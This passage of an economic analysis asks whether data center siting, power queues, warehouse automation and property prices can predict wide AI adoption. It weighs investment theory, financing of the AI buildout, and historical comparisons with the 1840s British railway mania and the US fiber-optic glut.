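# Physical infrastructure as a leading indicator of transformative AI deployment

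## The four signals and what they are meant to predict

AI runs on computers housed in large buildings that need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Companies take years to arrange these and leave public traces as they go. Some forecasters therefore ask whether tracking buildings and power lines can show how fast AI is spreading through the economy before official figures on output and jobs do.

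These forecasters want to predict transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution or electrification. A change that large requires diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular use by firms and households, as distinct from its invention or capability. A laboratory may have a model that can keep a company's accounts long before many companies use it for that. The forecasters hope that construction is a leading indicator of diffusion, a measurement that usually turns before the thing it predicts. They look at four signals in particular: where companies put data centers, who is waiting for a power connection, how fast warehouses convert to robotic handling, and what happens to property prices.

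### What observers can record

Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the ones relevant here mainly train or run AI models. The US Census Bureau publishes construction spending every month. According to Our World in Data, its estimates rest on a survey in which the owners of sampled projects report the value of the work done each month until completion. The headline figures include data centers under private offices, which makes them awkward to use. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), private office spending is at an annual rate of $145.6 billion, up 39.5 percent in a year, which could be mistaken for an office boom. *Diving Deeper Into Construction Spending*, from NAIOP, a trade association for commercial property developers, warns of this mistake and mentions that contractors asked for more detail for years. Peck (2026), in *Data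 center boom stays red-hot*, charts the separate data center series that now exists, which rose from $1.64 billion in January 2014 to $105.19 billion in October 2026, both at annual rates. It passed spending on ordinary offices in April 2025.

Spending totals do not show which sites are being built or how big they are. Forecasters track this with a database that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI builds from satellite images, local permits and company statements. A data center can look like a warehouse from above, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together identify one: cooling units with fans outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The institute estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

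An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for permission to connect to the power grid. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), a yearly report from a US national laboratory, compiles these lists from more than 50 grid operators, but only for power plants. Customers who want very large amounts of power, called large loads (75 megawatts or more in Texas), wait in a separate queue. Texas is the best place to see both queues because ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, reports on them every month. At the end of June 2026, ERCOT (2026) counted 463 gigawatts of proposed power plants and batteries. The large-load queue stood at 438 gigawatts that month, according to Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*. The two totals are close by coincidence, but the first is power that developers want to sell and the second is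 power that customers want to buy. Only the large-load queue is directly relevant to AI. The highest demand the whole Texas grid had ever met in a June was 82.8 gigawatts.

Warehouse conversions are less well documented. A conversion, or retrofit, equips an existing warehouse with robots that move, sort or pick goods. The US has no official data series on them. The Census Bureau groups warehouses with shops under commercial construction, and the robots count as equipment. Observers must rely on company announcements, permits for electrical and fire-safety work, robot makers' sales and occasional surveys, so this signal arrives irregularly.

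Data on property prices are plentiful. County offices record sales as they happen, brokers publish rents and vacancy rates (usually every quarter), and the share prices of listed property companies change every trading day. Property prices attract forecasters because they reflect buyers' expectations about the future. One way to infer those expectations is from the capitalization rate, a building's yearly net income divided by its price. If an office building earns $5 million a year and sells for $100 million, its rate is 5 percent. If similar buildings with the same income later sell for $80 million, the rate has risen to 6.25 percent, and buyers either have become more pessimistic about future rents or want a higher return for some other reason. Most of the work in interpreting the change is determining which explanation applies.

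### Capability, computing and use

People who argue about the speed of AI often confuse three quantities: what AI can do, how much computing capacity exists, and how widely firms and households use AI. Each has its own measure, and they do not rise and fall together.

For capability, a common yardstick is the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. For computing, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the IT power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. IT power is the electricity that a site's computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads.

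AI use is slower to develop and harder to measure. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on public data about AI, points to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks and publishes new results every two weeks. *Fortune*, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), put the share of US businesses using AI in that survey at a quarter. Even that share overstates how deeply firms use AI, as Soto and colleagues cite other surveys in which many firms report some use but it remains shallow.

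This distinction matters when interpreting data center construction. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* defines an AI data center by its specialized hardware, and notes that the operator may use it to experiment on models, train them or deploy them. Only deployment puts AI in front of customers, so a company could double its capacity and use the entire addition for training without increasing diffusion. Use can also grow without new construction if a more efficient model serves more customers on the same chips.

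### The chain from plan to productivity

Nine steps lead from a company's decision to build to a visible change in the economy, and outsiders can observe some of them much better than others.

| Step | What an outsider can observe | Signal at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Announcements, land purchases, requests for power | Power queue; land prices |
| Permit | Building, water and air-quality permits | Data center siting |
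| Power | Grid studies, approvals, substations | Power queue |
| Shell | Cleared land, roofs, construction spending | Data center siting |
| Chips | Cooling equipment, chip sales, spending on computers | Data center siting, in part |
| AI services | Prices, revenue, numbers of users | None |
| Use in firms | Business surveys | None directly |
| Reorganized workplaces | Robots in warehouses, changes in office space | Warehouse conversions; office prices |
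| Measured productivity | National accounts | None |

The sequence is looser in practice than in a table. Companies order chips before the building is finished, and some run a site on its own gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. Customers can also use AI services from older data centers, so they don't have to wait for any particular new building to open. The general sequence still holds, and it matches the one that Soto and colleagues take from research on earlier general-purpose technologies. Capability improves and costs fall before investment and adoption become widespread, and measurable productivity gains follow.

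Data center siting and the power queue both belong to the first five steps and concern the supply of computing. An observer with only these two signals must make assumptions about every step from AI services onward. They are also an incomplete measure of supply. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works, so construction spending captures about a third of the total.

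Warehouse conversions come near the other end of the chain. A warehouse full of working robots is already a case of diffusion, so conversions can predict only later effects, chiefly productivity. They are also weakly connected to the earlier steps, since much warehouse automation runs on computers inside the building and would not need a giant data center. Property prices have no fixed place in the chain, because the price of land beside a substation depends on plans at the start, while the price of an office tower depends on what buyers think AI will do to office work, several steps later.

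### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists sort indicators by whether they change before, during or after the activity they track. In house building, permits are a leading indicator. A builder usually needs one before digging a foundation, so a rise in permits tends to come before a rise in construction over the following months. The number of carpenters at work is a coincident indicator, because it rises and falls with construction. Property tax receipts are a lagging indicator, since new houses reach the tax roll after builders finish them.

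Economists do the same for the whole economy. Building permits for new private housing are one of ten components of the Leading Economic Index, which the Conference Board designed to turn about seven months before the economy does (*US Leading Indicators*, 2025). A companion index uses coincident measures such as payroll employment and personal income.

A leading indicator predicts a particular outcome. Soto and colleagues call data center construction a leading indicator of *anticipated computing demand*, because the buildings go up before anyone fills them with computers. That claim is modest and easy to accept. Treating the same series as a leading indicator of AI use or productivity adds several more steps of the chain, each of which needs its own evidence.

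### Four tests for a signal

**Lead time** is the interval between a signal and the event it predicts. Large AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Power queues extend further ahead. Henry's *Large Load Update*, written when the Texas large-load queue was a little over 200 gigawatts, reports that most projects aimed to start up by the second quarter of 2028 and the last by the end of 2031. But the Census Bureau warns that a trend in one category of construction may take as long as eight months to establish, which would use up more than half the lead time for a site that opens in a little over a year.

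**Conversion rate** is the share of planned or requested capacity that companies eventually build and use. Power plants have the longest record. The American Public Power Association, citing Berkeley Lab's July 2026 figures, reports that 13 percent of the capacity developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and that developers had withdrawn 75 percent. They withdrew more than 40 percent even after signing a connection agreement.

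A fair conversion rate has to come from requests old enough for their outcomes to be known. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) had 445.8 gigawatts of large-load requests and 5.9 gigawatts observed in operation, a ratio of 1.3 percent. Many of those requests are recent, and they run to 2033, so the eventual rate could be far higher, though nobody yet knows by how much. This uncertainty matters more than the size of the queue, because the forecast does not change if requests double while the conversion rate halves.

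**False alarms** are cases in which the signal turns and the predicted event does not follow. The Leading Economic Index fell through 2022 and 2023, and many economists forecast a US recession that never came. In June 2026 building permits fell across most categories, yet the Conference Board raised its growth forecast for the year from 1.8 to 1.9 percent and said strong AI-related investment should support the economy (*Leading Economic Index*, 2026). The AI buildout is now large enough to distort older indicators. A signal can also stay flat while AI spreads. Forecasters should count both kinds of error, which they cannot do with data from boom years alone.

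The last test is whether the signal is **specific to AI** or would have moved even if AI had not advanced. Data centers made up almost 90 percent of the Texas large-load queue in June 2026, but they also store files and run ordinary software, and Henry's figures count cryptocurrency mines among the requests. Warehouse owners also buy robots when wages rise or online shopping grows. Property prices respond to interest rates and remote work, and are probably the least specific to AI of the four signals.

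Earlier signals tend to be weaker evidence. Developers can request power early because a request costs little compared with a building, but for the same reason many requests never lead to one. ERCOT's queue had grown to an estimated 474 gigawatts by August 2026, when the Texas governor called for an audit of every data center in it and ERCOT delayed its first batch review (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause on data centers*). An operating data center is much stronger evidence, but it comes years later.

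### Lock-in

Buildings also matter because they are hard to undo. Past investment can make it expensive to change course, which is called lock-in. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces the survival of the standard typewriter keyboard to three causes. The parts of the system depended on each other (typists trained for the machines that offices owned), costs per user fell as the system grew, and the investment in training was expensive to reverse. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents a simple model of lock-in. Buyers with different tastes arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose a buyer would pay $10 extra for technology B, and each earlier adopter adds $1 to a technology's value. Once A leads by more than ten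 adopters, that buyer takes A too, and so does everyone after. Small early accidents can therefore decide which technology wins, and it need not be the better one. For a forecaster, money sunk into a site that a company cannot easily put to another use is better evidence of the company's intentions than a press release, though the site will remain even if those intentions turn out to be wrong.

### Four views

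Forecasters who accept these definitions still disagree about how well the signals predict wide AI use. Some think heavy construction shows that wide use is coming, because companies would not make such large, irreversible investments without good reason to expect customers. Others reply that construction shows investors' hopes, which have run far ahead of use before. Others, citing the electrification of factories, argue that a new technology is not widely used until firms have rebuilt their workplaces around it, so the customers' buildings are the ones to watch. And some think most construction is the wrong thing to watch, because AI spreads as software through the phones, laptops and office programs people already have.

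## The view that heavy building shows wide AI use is coming

The case for this view starts from the fact that data centers go up before their computers arrive. Soto and colleagues, who use construction only to predict demand for computers, judged in July 2026 that the US economy was still in a buildout phase. They add that a clear slowdown in investment could mean that companies had enough capacity or had lowered their expected returns.

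Other analysts draw a stronger conclusion from the same spending: wide AI use is coming. The companies that build data centers see their customers' orders, and some of them know what unreleased models can do. If they spend hundreds of billions of dollars, they probably expect many paying customers. Spending billions on a building is better evidence of that expectation than an announcement, which costs almost nothing.

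Once a building is ready, the remaining steps can go quickly. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that over the past year it had nearly halved the time it takes to put a delivered chip into use in its largest regions. Customers had quickly bought the extra capacity it opened that quarter, and demand still exceeded supply. Nearly 90 percent of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the leading AI developers, which may use much of their capacity for training. This figure shows a broad customer base but not how much AI those customers use, because cloud revenue also comes from storage, databases and other computing that involves no AI.

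### The scale of the spending

Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that investment in computing infrastructure had reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of the year, up from 0.7 percent. It added together data center construction, networking equipment and computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. Epoch AI attributed all of that extra computer spending to AI, which would make the estimate too high if ordinary offices also bought more computers, and too low if companies cut other purchases to pay for AI.

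The share of GDP also overstates how much the buildout adds to US output, because the US imports much of the hardware. Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global, a financial information company, found that US GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about half a percentage point larger than it would have been if data center and related high-tech spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

Most of the money comes from five companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion. The 2026 figure is 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent for telecommunications at the height of its late-1990s boom. The comparison is rough because the companies' totals include warehouses,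 offices and sites abroad.

The spending has become a strain even for these companies. Epoch AI projected in June that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. In *AI's payback math*, Chang (2026) reported in August that Amazon's spending had already pushed its free cash flow over the previous 12 months below zero, for the first time since 2023. Microsoft was still generating more cash than it spent. People who hold this view think the strain makes the signal more credible, because the companies are giving up money they could have paid to shareholders.

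### What an irreversible decision reveals

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* lays out in detail the theory economists use to interpret decisions like these. Business schools teach that a company should invest when a project's expected value at least equals its cost. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains why that rule fails when a company can't get its money back and could have waited to learn more.

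In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent. The expected sales of a factory built today are worth $1,100 in today's money, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $386. Waiting is better by $86 because the company avoids owning a factory if the price falls. It should build now only if the factory costs less than $642.

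An observer can also use this example to infer what a company believes from its decision to build. Suppose a company that could have waited builds the $800 factory today. If the price rises, it ends up $27 better off than if it had waited, because the extra year of sales is worth more than the cost of paying for the factory a year sooner. If the price falls, it ends up $200 worse off, because it would not have built if it had waited. Building early therefore makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of a high price is at least 88 percent. An observer who relied on the business-school rule would infer a chance of only 20 percent.

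The margin can be large in more realistic models too. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) let both the benefits and the cost of a project vary continuously, and found that under ordinary assumptions a company may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. AI companies have a further reason to wait, because the cost of computing has fallen steeply and next year's chips will probably do more for the same money.

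The inference depends heavily on whether the company could have waited. Pindyck makes an exception for a company that expects a rival to enter a market with room for only one. That company has no option to wait, so the observer is back to inferring a 20 percent chance. The big AI builders sell to many of the same customers, and fear of one another may explain their haste just as well as confidence in demand does. Their spending is still evidence that they expect customers, but much weaker evidence than the theory first suggests.

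### From spending to a forecast

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much more productive AI equipment must have become for the five companies' spending to break even. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, which implies a stock worth $620 billion. In their model, total spending of $2,452 billion for 2024 to 2027 pays for one last round of replacing the old stock, a single large expansion, and three years of replacing a quarter of the larger stock. That total is enough to expand the stock to about 2.7 times its old size. Since the best size of the stock rises in proportion to productivity in the model, the companies are acting as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

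Wachter and Wachter calculate that this alone would add about 5 percentage points to US growth by 2030, and much more if further breakthroughs follow. They contrast their figure with a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who examined which tasks AI could perform and expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

At the end of 2025, three quarters of the "revealed" spending was still a plan or a projection, a weakness the method was supposed to avoid. The companies had spent only $607 billion of the $2,452 billion. The amount for 2026 came mostly from company forecasts, and Wachter and Wachter estimated the $1,090 billion for 2027 themselves because no company had issued formal guidance.

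Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be collectively too optimistic, and that companies in a winner-take-all race may each invest as if they will win, which pushes total spending too high. To check how much the race matters, they repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The required productivity gain ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. Racing alone therefore does not account for the spending, but the check does not show whether the companies are right about the technology. The model also has no separate step in which customers learn to use AI. It counts what the AI sector produces as output, so it assumes much of the diffusion that a forecaster wants to predict.

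### How long the parts last

How much a building commits its owner depends on which parts of it last. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, and report these estimates in their accounts.

| Asset | Expected life | How specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | Microsoft: 2–6 years; Amazon: 5–6 years; Meta: 5.5 years for most | High |
| Data center buildings | Microsoft: up to 15 years until June 2026, now 25; Amazon: up to 40 years | Moderate |
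| Substations | Commonly 30–40 years or more | Low |
| Gas power plants | Commonly 30–40 years | Low |

The lives for substations and gas plants are typical planning figures in the power industry. By comparison, owners wrote off steel mills and railway track over 40 to 45 years, according to an analysis reported by Fortune (2026).

Estimates of how long chips last are disputed. The investor Michael Burry has accused the big technology companies of overestimating chip lifespans, which would understate their costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its equipment in early 2025, citing the pace of AI development, and took charges of about $920 million on equipment it retired early. Around the same time, Meta lengthened its estimate, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4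 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Cooper (2026) points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that both companies could be right, because an estimated life depends on when each owner plans to replace its machines.

The chips can run longer than any of these estimates. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, finds that Google and Microsoft kept older AI chips in their clouds for seven to nine years, and that one research cluster replaced less than 1 percent of its chips a year. But Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that a chip still working in old age doesn't show that the investment earned enough. A chip earns the most when it is new, as Zeoli also argues, and the owner needs those early years to recover the cost.

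Most of the money therefore goes into the parts that commit the owner for the shortest time. About two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was on short-lived assets, mainly chips. At the end of June, according to its annual report, Microsoft's servers, network equipment and software had cost it $215.9 billion, up 63 percent in a year, and its buildings $182.7 billion, up 33 percent. If Microsoft lost faith in AI, it could stop replacing servers and shed most of that commitment in about six years.

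The longest commitments are in land, buildings and power, which the company using the computers often doesn't own. Utilities build substations and power plants that will outlast several generations of chips, and may ask large customers for minimum payments to share the risk. Landlords own many of the buildings. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, and BTW Media has since put them at $329.1 billion. These contracts bind Microsoft for years, but a landlord whose tenant leaves is left with the building.

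Forecasters can also mistake an accounting change for a slowdown in building. When Microsoft extended the estimated life of its buildings to 25 years, accounting rules moved many future leases out of its capital spending. Its capital spending forecast for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not otherwise changed.

### Whether capacity finds its own uses

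Supporters of this view also think that construction helps cause wide use, because data centers cost much more to build than to run. In Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and networks for a gigawatt of IT power cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. If electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, powering them all year costs about $0.5 billion. Even if cooling, staff and repairs double that, running the site for a year costs about a fifth of the $5.2 billion. So an owner with idle machines would do better to rent them out at a steep discount than to switch them off.

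Pindyck's widget factory works the same way. If the price of a widget falls to $50, a company that has already built its factory will keep producing, while one that waited will never start. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. Pindyck mentions foreign companies that kept selling in the US long after the strong dollar that attracted them had weakened. Likewise, data centers built on overly high hopes could supply cheap computing for years, and people could then afford many uses of AI that are now too expensive.

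Some evidence suggests that suppliers work to create demand. In July 2026, after a year-long trial with 164 customers, Microsoft announced a unit that will place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers to build AI systems for them. But Microsoft was short of capacity at the time, so idle machines can't be the reason. It wasn't giving capacity away either, since in June it had begun charging for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, by usage. So in the current boom, the price-cutting part of the argument is still largely a prediction about what owners would do if demand fell short.

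Cheap computing might also fail to spread AI very far. Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of each use of AI from the one-time cost of fitting it into a company's own systems. Spare data centers reduce the first cost but do little to reduce the second. If prices fell, companies that already use AI heavily could use much more of it while other companies' use stayed the same, and developers could use the spare capacity to train models.

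If the argument is right, AI use would grow fastest after companies had overbuilt, when prices were low and they had little reason to build more. A forecaster who expected AI use to slow because construction had fallen would then be wrong.

### Reselling and reusing sites

One objection is that data centers are less irreversible than this view assumes, because an owner who changes course can sell or repurpose the site. For example, the AI company xAI built its Colossus 1 data center inside a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the electronics maker Foxconn built only a fraction of the $10 billion display factory it promised in 2017, and Microsoft later put a data center on land that the local government had prepared for the project. IREN, which now rents out AI computing, started as a bitcoin miner and already had sites with large power connections.

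All three sites moved into AI from uses that had disappointed or paid less. An owner leaving AI because demand had collapsed would be selling in much worse conditions. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which its owner can sell only to another steel company, and that company will pay little if demand for steel has fallen. The same would apply to specialized AI chips, since every likely buyer would have too many of them. A grid connection is easier to sell because a factory or an ordinary cloud company could use it too. The building falls in between, since its heavy cooling and power equipment would be worth little to most other tenants.

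Building is weaker evidence of expected demand when the owner could recover part of the cost by reselling, but it is still evidence. Suppose the owner of Pindyck's $800 factory could sell it for $700 next year if the price of widgets fell. If the price did fall, building early would then cost only $64 more than waiting, instead of $200. A company able to wait would build at once if it thought the chance of a high price was at least 70 percent, compared with 88 percent when the factory was worth only the widgets it could make.

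## The view that building shows investors' hopes rather than use

Even if a company builds only when it expects many customers, it may be wrong. Forecasters who stress this treat construction as a measure of what investors hope for and how cheaply they can raise money. These forecasters can still think AI is useful. Railways and the Internet changed the economy, though many of the people who paid for the early networks were ruined.

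Several writers apply this argument to AI. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, by the economist Servaas Storm (2025), predicts that "the AI data-center investment bubble will pop". The investor Paul Kedrosky told The Ringer (2026) that avoiding a bubble now would be "the first time in economic history". Liaquat Ahamed, a historian of finance, compared AI spending with earlier investment booms in Fortune (2026) and wrote, "They did not end well." *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, by Mark MacCarthy (2026), accepts that data centers are scarce today but predicts that companies will build too many.

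Storm's prediction of a crash rests partly on the claim that adding more data, chips and money to AI models must fail. Models have improved quickly since December 2025, so that reason now looks weak. The historical argument doesn't depend on that claim, because trains and fiber-optic cables worked as their engineers intended.

Optimism about AI also tends to make capital cheaper. Investors pay more for the shares of companies that build data centers, and lenders ask for less protection, so building becomes cheap just when it looks most profitable. Fortune (2026), reporting on a JPMorgan analysis, gives an example in which a company spends $15 million per megawatt and its market value rises by $25 million, so its shareholders gain from building before it has a tenant. According to the same article, loans cover more than 85 percent of project costs on average, so some owners have little of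 their own money at risk. A forecaster who treats lenders' confidence as independent support for builders' confidence is probably counting the same optimism twice.

### British railways in the 1840s

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so their plans are in Parliament's records. Construction usually began about a year after approval and took several more years, so approvals were an early signal, much like data center permits today. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the mileage approved each year, and *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) adds the miles open to traffic and what they earned.

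| Year | Miles Parliament approved | Miles open | Yearly revenue per open mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | £3,280 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | £3,470 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | £3,300 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £2,870 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £2,080 |

In 1846 alone, Parliament approved twice the railway mileage that had been open in 1844. The network tripled to 6,890 miles by 1851, but total revenue only doubled, from about £7.3 million in 1844 to £15.3 million in 1851 (miles multiplied by revenue per mile). An observer of construction would probably have expected railway use to triple.

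Railway companies also left many of their planned lines unfinished, just as developers today request power for speculative projects, many of which they don't complete. Parliament approved about 9,400 miles of railway from 1844 to 1847, but the network grew by only about 4,650 miles from 1844 to 1851.

The lines that did open disappointed their owners. Promoters had told investors that a mile would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year before running expenses, or 10 percent of its cost. Actual costs were 50 to 100 percent higher, and most new lines seem to have brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, or 2.5 to 5 percent of their cost. An index of railway shares fell 64 percent from the summer of 1845 to the end of 1849.

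Railway construction continued after investors had lost faith. Spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's whole budget of about £50 million, and even in 1850 it was higher than in any year before 1845. Odlyzko explains that shareholders had already sunk so much money that they preferred to finish the lines and earn a little rather than abandon them and earn nothing. Approvals were misleading in the opposite direction, since they had almost stopped by 1850 although total railway revenue was still rising.

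Some lines still earned less than forecast a decade later. The East Anglian Railway was formed from three companies whose plans Parliament approved in 1845. The companies had forecast yearly revenue of £1,070 a mile, but the railway earned £687 a mile in 1855. Across the whole network, revenue per mile in 1851 was about a third below its 1844 level.

An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, was about half as large as the one in the 1840s. Investors' enthusiasm collapsed then too, but within a few years the lines were successful and people decided that the boom had ended too soon. Odlyzko traces the overconfidence of the 1840s to that experience. A skeptic who said in both decades that builders were adding more railway than people would use would have been wrong about the 1830s.

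### US fiber-optic cable

American telecom companies made a similar mistake with fiber-optic cable. They laid more than $90 billion of it in four years, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. Many justified the expense by claiming that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Yochi Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traced the claim to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom.

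People familiar with the matter told Dreazen that UUNet routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. The company was in effect measuring use by construction, and other companies then used its figure to justify building more. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998, with WorldCom as its only source.

Odlyzko, who then worked at AT&T Labs, was among the first to question the figure. In *Internet growth*, he estimated that traffic was growing about 100 percent a year. At that rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years, compared with about 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days. Traffic had grown at roughly the faster rate in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public, and companies kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed.

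By 2002 only 2.7 percent of the installed fiber was in use, according to the research firm TeleGeography. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports that cable makers disputed such figures because averages ignore busy periods. It also reports that a 2001 study by the bank Merrill Lynch put use of active capacity at 3 percent, and that the bank raised its estimate to 10.7 percent for 2002. By either estimate, most of the capacity was idle.

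Prices fell accordingly. A standard yearly lease on the route between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million in early 2000 and $200,000 about two years later, according to Light Reading. Dreazen reports that prices fell by an average of 65 percent a year. If traffic doubles while its price falls 65 percent, revenue shrinks by 30 percent, so even fast growth in use couldn't save companies that had borrowed to build. The sector had more than 60 bankruptcies, according to Communications of the ACM.

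Filling cables that are 2.7 percent full takes a 37-fold increase in traffic. That would take just over five years if traffic doubled annually, and almost 11 if it grew 40 percent a year, the rate that the Internet pioneer Vint Cerf thought possible for 2003. Better equipment also let each fiber carry more, which lengthened the wait. It took until 2011 for companies to lay as much cable in a year as they had in 2000, and much of the old capacity was still unused then.

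### How companies pay for the AI buildout

The largest AI builders are in a stronger position than the telecom companies were, because their existing businesses earn a great deal of cash. But their spending has grown faster than that cash. Epoch AI based its June projection on trends from 2023 to early 2026, when capital spending grew about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent.

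Spending overtook cash flow when Epoch AI expected. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent about $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results. Together the four were about $26 billion short. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet would not have run short until early 2027 and Meta until later that year. This is weak evidence that the strain is growing faster than expected, because it covers only one quarter and Alphabet's figure included a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union.

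A company can also run short of cash without making a loss. Epoch AI points out that all five companies it follows remain profitable, because they pay for chips upfront but spread the cost over several years in their accounts. JPMorgan also sees the companies as strong, and expects their yearly operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027. But it expects their capital spending to exceed $1.1 trillion that year, which would leave about $200 billion to raise from other sources.

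Much of that money will be borrowed. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift from cash flow to debt that has already begun. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* estimates that private lenders, such as investment funds, have supplied about $200 billion, though nobody can observe the total directly. Companies that specialize in renting out AI computing have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.

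Some of the debt is not on the technology companies' balance sheets. Columbia Business School cites a data center project linked to Meta with about $27 billion of financing, and reports that its professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh argues such deals move risk around without reducing it. These deals also make spending weaker evidence of demand, because a pension fund that buys part of a data center's debt mostly relies on what others tell it about customers' orders.

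Suppliers have also begun to finance their customers. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fails to sell through early 2032. Nvidia has also put $30 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to *The economics of the AI boom*. If OpenAI spends that money on computing that runs on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia is funding part of the demand for its own products. But these two deals are too small to account for the boom. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

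### What the AI developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest customers for new data centers, so their finances affect whether the demand will last. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost triple the figure a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months before, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026). But OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

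Anthropic has grown faster. MacCarthy reports that its revenue rose from $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But it expects to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade, or about $52 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of about $33 billion in early 2026.

Both companies therefore have real customers, but their commitments assume many more. As long as OpenAI spends more than it earns, paying for data centers depends on investors who share the builders' hopes. If those investors lost confidence, demand for computing could fall even if people used ChatGPT as much as before.

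### Whether existing computers are busy

People who reject the comparison with fiber reply that customers want more AI computing than companies can supply. The journalist Derek Thompson became less confident that AI was a bubble because revenue was surging alongside spending, whereas revenue had lagged spending in earlier booms.

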